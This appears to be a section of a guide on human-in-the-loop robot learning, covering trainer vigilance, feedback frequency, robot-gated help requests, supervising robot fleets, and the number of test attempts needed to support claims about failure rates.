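At an error rate of 1%, a trainer waits five hours on average to see a single mistake. People become less alert during long, uneventful watching, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. If the trainer misses half of the mistakes, a robot that fails 2% of the time appears to fail 1% of the time. A program that treats her silence as approval, like Expert Intervention Learning, also learns that the mistakes she missed were acceptable.

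Asking the trainer more questions may not keep her alert. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier research in which people teaching a learning program became bored and frustrated when its questions came too often. Some said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. But these people had too much to respond to, so their reports are only indirect evidence about someone watching a robot that rarely fails.

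Skilled behaviour can also be harder to judge, because the remaining differences are small and the movements may be fast. In Bignold's own experiment, though, the students gave advice more often in situations that the simulated car reached only after it had learned to drive well, and the researchers suggest that these situations were easier to judge. But the students had been told the best solution and only had to judge or suggest a direction, which is easier than checking a folded shirt for a slightly crooked collar.

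New conditions can bring the beginner's errors back. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people corrected a single robot, and the researchers then tested its policy on two other robots of the same model. On the three harder tasks, the policy could do worse than it had before any corrections. The researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Since switching to another robot of the same model can cause such problems, a trainer can't assume that a skill learned with one cup will work with another.

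### Whether the best amount of feedback falls

Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much feedback works best at different stages of learning. They simulated the arms of two robots, the small humanoid NAO and the industrial KUKA, with two to seven movable joints. The arm earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target. Whenever a movement took the hand further from the target, a program acting as the teacher could report a mistake, and the arm then undid the movement and tried another.

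The researchers set the teacher's probability of checking a movement to values from 0 to 0.99, and trained 20 learners at each value. They tested every learner with learning, feedback and undoing switched off. The table compares almost constant feedback (0.99) with none. "Early" means when the fastest group first reached a set failure rate, which ranged from 10% to 75% depending on the arm. "Best result" compares the lowest failure rates the two groups reached at any point in training.

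| Simulated arm | Change in failure rate, early | Change in failure rate, best result | Best frequency for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | 20 points lower | 4 points lower | 0.7 or more |
| NAO, 4 joints | 50 points lower | 3 points higher | None reliably beat no feedback |
| KUKA, 2 joints | 11 points higher | 4 points lower | 0.3 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | 11 points higher | 2 points higher | None reliably beat no feedback |
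| KUKA, 7 joints | 9 points higher | 2 points lower | 0.5 |

The best feedback frequency changed as the learners improved, but it did not consistently rise or fall. Only the four-joint NAO arm fit the expectation that a trainer should give frequent feedback early and then less. For the two-joint KUKA arm, the researchers tried the opposite schedule, starting with no feedback, then raising the frequency to 0.5 and finally to 0.99. Over the whole of training, this schedule worked better than either extreme alone, although performance dropped briefly after each switch.

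Harnack and colleagues think that frequent correction can make practice too easy. An arm that has to undo almost every bad movement rarely reaches bad positions, so it doesn't learn to get out of them, and in the test nobody undoes its mistakes. In early training, the most useful correction frequencies were those that lowered an untrained arm's failure rate only slightly, to between 78% and 95% of its rate without feedback. An engineer can measure this reduction before training begins.

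The study shows that withdrawing feedback on a fixed timetable can be wrong for the task. It also gives a trainer a reason to let a robot make some harmless mistakes while she is still there to help. It doesn't show that a person should give more feedback to a skilled robot, because the program giving feedback, unlike a person, didn't get tired or have other work to do.

### Letting the robot ask

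A trainer who decides for herself when to take over has to watch all the time. In Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, the robot asks for help instead, and she sets a budget for how often it may ask. The method works as follows:

1. Several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the human data, propose an action. The more they disagree, the more unfamiliar the situation.
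2. A value function estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task, discounted by how long that takes. One minus this estimate is the risk.
3. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks for help when either number is higher than in 99% of the situations it has met so far.
4. It takes control back when its intended action is close to the trainer's and the risk is below its usual (median) level.

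Risk matters because a familiar situation can still be difficult, such as when a ring has to go over a peg. After training on this task in simulation, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a robot whose trainer had chosen when to step in. When a physical robot routed a cable around four pegs, the two methods succeeded in 12 and 10 of 15 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance.

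The robot's requests didn't reduce the steering. During training on the ring task, the trainer made about 44 movements per successful attempt when the robot asked for help, but only 20 when she chose the moment herself. She was interrupted less often, with 0.88 takeovers per attempt instead of 1.49. Hoque and colleagues define the total burden as

burden = takeovers × (cost of switching + steering steps per takeover)

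With these figures, the robot's requests are less of a burden only if each switch takes her as much effort as about 38 steps of steering. But the formula leaves out the effort of watching, and when she chose the moment herself, she also had to watch the roughly 97 steps per attempt that the robot controlled.

To test the effect on attention, the researchers had ten people each supervise three simulated robots. When the robots asked for help, participants played a card-matching game between requests. When participants chose when to help, they watched all three robots and had no time for the game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 when people chose when to help. Participants also found ThriftyDAgger less tiring and frustrating. An older method interrupted people 22 times per session, compared with eight for ThriftyDAgger, and the robots completed only three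 tasks. Asking for help is therefore useful only if the robot asks at the right times.

A fixed budget doesn't shrink as the robot improves. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this with AIM, a program that learns to predict when an expert would step in. AIM scores the expert's actions −1 and scores the robot's actions +1 when they clearly differ from what the expert did in the same situation. As the robot starts to act like the expert, its scores fall and it asks for help less often.

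In a driving simulator, they gave every method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention:

| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Steps the expert steered | Total steps of practice | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Robot | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert's own success rate was 84%. AIM used more steering from the expert than HG-DAgger did, but it required less watching, since the expert didn't have to follow the other 5,800 steps. The expert was a trained program, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with the requests.

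A robot can be wrong without asking for help. *Physical AI* notes that a threshold for requesting help works only as well as the estimates behind it. In one example from Cai and colleagues, a method that relied on disagreement between copies of the policy didn't ask for help when a car in front turned suddenly, but did ask on a bend that the robot could already handle.

| Way of stepping back | What it saves | What can go wrong | When it suits |
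|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, such as Christiano's halving of the question rate whenever practice doubles | The effort of deciding | It takes no account of how the robot is doing | Judging recordings, where a late answer breaks nothing |
| The trainer decides | Steering | She has to watch throughout, and may simply become more patient with mistakes | Early training, and any task where a mistake could hurt someone |
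| The robot asks | Watching | It doesn't ask about mistakes it fails to recognise | Later training, where fixed limits keep mistakes harmless |

### One trainer and many robots

A trainer who doesn't have to watch can help several robots. In the three-robot study, participants using ThriftyDAgger steered for about 179 of the 350 steps in a session, or 17% of the time for each robot. At that rate, one person could serve at most about six robots, and only if no two needed help at the same time.

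With more robots, somebody has to decide which one gets help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, compared rules for doing this and measured them by the return on human effort:

return = (supervisors / robots) × total reward / (1 + human time)

In their experiments, each completed task counted as 1 and human time was measured in hundreds of steps. Suppose ten supervisors and 100 robots have completed 500 tasks with 2,000 steps of help. The return is then 0.1 × 500 / 21, or about 2.4. If the totals later reach 2,000 tasks and 3,000 steps, the return rises to about 6.5. A rising return means that the robots are improving faster than they use up help.

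The researchers' rule sends people first to stuck robots, then to those unsure what to do, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. At the beginning, it leaves stuck robots alone so that people can spend their time steering the others. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With four physical arms and two people, the advantage was small. One likely reason is that a person may choose any of several equally good movements, which makes the robot look unsure when it needs no help.

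The simulated supervisors were programs that always understood the situation at once and switched between robots without delay. The measure also counts only the time spent helping, not the time a human supervisor would spend waiting for requests, which an employer would still have to pay for.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* removed the steering altogether. Demonstrations and then corrections brought the average success rate on the five tasks to 81%. Adding more robots to the correction stage had stopped helping on two tasks and made results worse on a third, possibly because people couldn't supervise them all. After that, the robots learned only from their own successes. When an attempt failed, the program took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and found the ten successful attempts with the most similar moments. It then trained the policy more often on what the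 robots had done at those moments in the successful attempts. The average success rate rose to 97%.

The largest run used 96 robots to pack phones. They made 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours, and nobody steered them. People still had to mark each result, reset each scene and watch for danger. Across the fleet, they had to do one mark and one reset every two and a half seconds. All the robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

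Someone with a single robot shouldn't expect the same result. With eight robots, this method made the policy worse on two of the tasks. With 16 robots, phone packing improved from 79% to 87%, but it fell to 64% when the policy learned equally from all its successes. Stepping back from corrections worked when there were enough varied successes to learn from, and a single robot would take months to make as many attempts as this fleet did in a day.

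### A test without the trainer

A trainer needs to know how the robot does without her, and its results during training can't tell her. On the ring task, both the robot that asked for help and the one whose trainer chose the moments succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts when a person could still step in. Alone, they succeeded 73% and 57% of the time. A fair test therefore needs strict rules:

1. Switch learning off and save the exact version under test.
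2. Before starting, write down what counts as success, the time limit, the number of attempts, and the starting positions and objects. Include positions and objects that the robot has never met.
3. Give no help. Keep a hand on the stop button, and count every stop, takeover or nudge as a failure, even if the robot might have recovered.
4. Count every attempt, including those that seem to have failed through bad luck.

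If the policy will run on other robots, the test should use other robots too. The phone-packing researchers tested each policy 60 times on each of two robots that had supplied no training data.

### How many attempts are enough

If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the trainer needs enough attempts that a robot with a rate of exactly 1% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through them without a failure. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495, that takes 299 attempts without a failure, or about 15 hours at three minutes each.

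| Claim, with 95% confidence | Attempts needed without a failure | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 3 hours |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 15 hours |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | 150 hours |

A robot's failure rate has to be well below 1% for it to pass the 15-hour test reliably. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing, and with 0.1%, a 74% chance. A trainer can allow for one failure by planning 473 attempts, or two by planning 628, but she has to choose before she starts. If she plans 299 attempts and extends the test to 473 after a failure, a robot that fails 1% of the time has almost an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

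By this standard, even very good published results are weaker than they look. AutoSERL's 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%. The phone-packing robots failed in 2 of 120 attempts (1.7%), but their true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5.9%, by the method that *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses for its error margins. Even 120 successes out of 120 would not be enough to show a failure rate below 1%.

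The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the 299 attempts are spread over ten objects, each object gets about 30, and 30 attempts without a failure support only the claim that the robot fails with that object less than 10% of the time. A robot that failed with one object 5% of the time, and never with the others, would still have a 21% chance of passing the whole test. Spreading the test over several days helps, because attempts made one after another in the same light are less independent than the formula assumes.

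### When to start giving feedback again

A robot needs to be tested again when it is given a new object, tool, camera or room, and after any further learning, because learning changes the policy that passed. A robot that keeps learning at work should therefore keep using the last policy that passed until the new one has passed too.

Between tests, the trainer can check a random sample of recordings. If she watches 20 attempts a week from a robot that fails 1% of the time, she'll see at least one failure in 18% of weeks, so a single harmless failure is a reason to check more recordings. She'd see two or more in fewer than 2% of weeks, so that is a good time to take the robot out of service and start giving feedback again. If the failure rate has risen to 10%, this rule has a 61% chance of catching it each week. A rise to 2% would usually go unnoticed for months.

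A failure that could have injured someone is a reason to stop at once, however few failures there have been. After retraining, the trainer should test the robot on the old objects as well as the new one, in case the new training has overwritten something it learned earlier.
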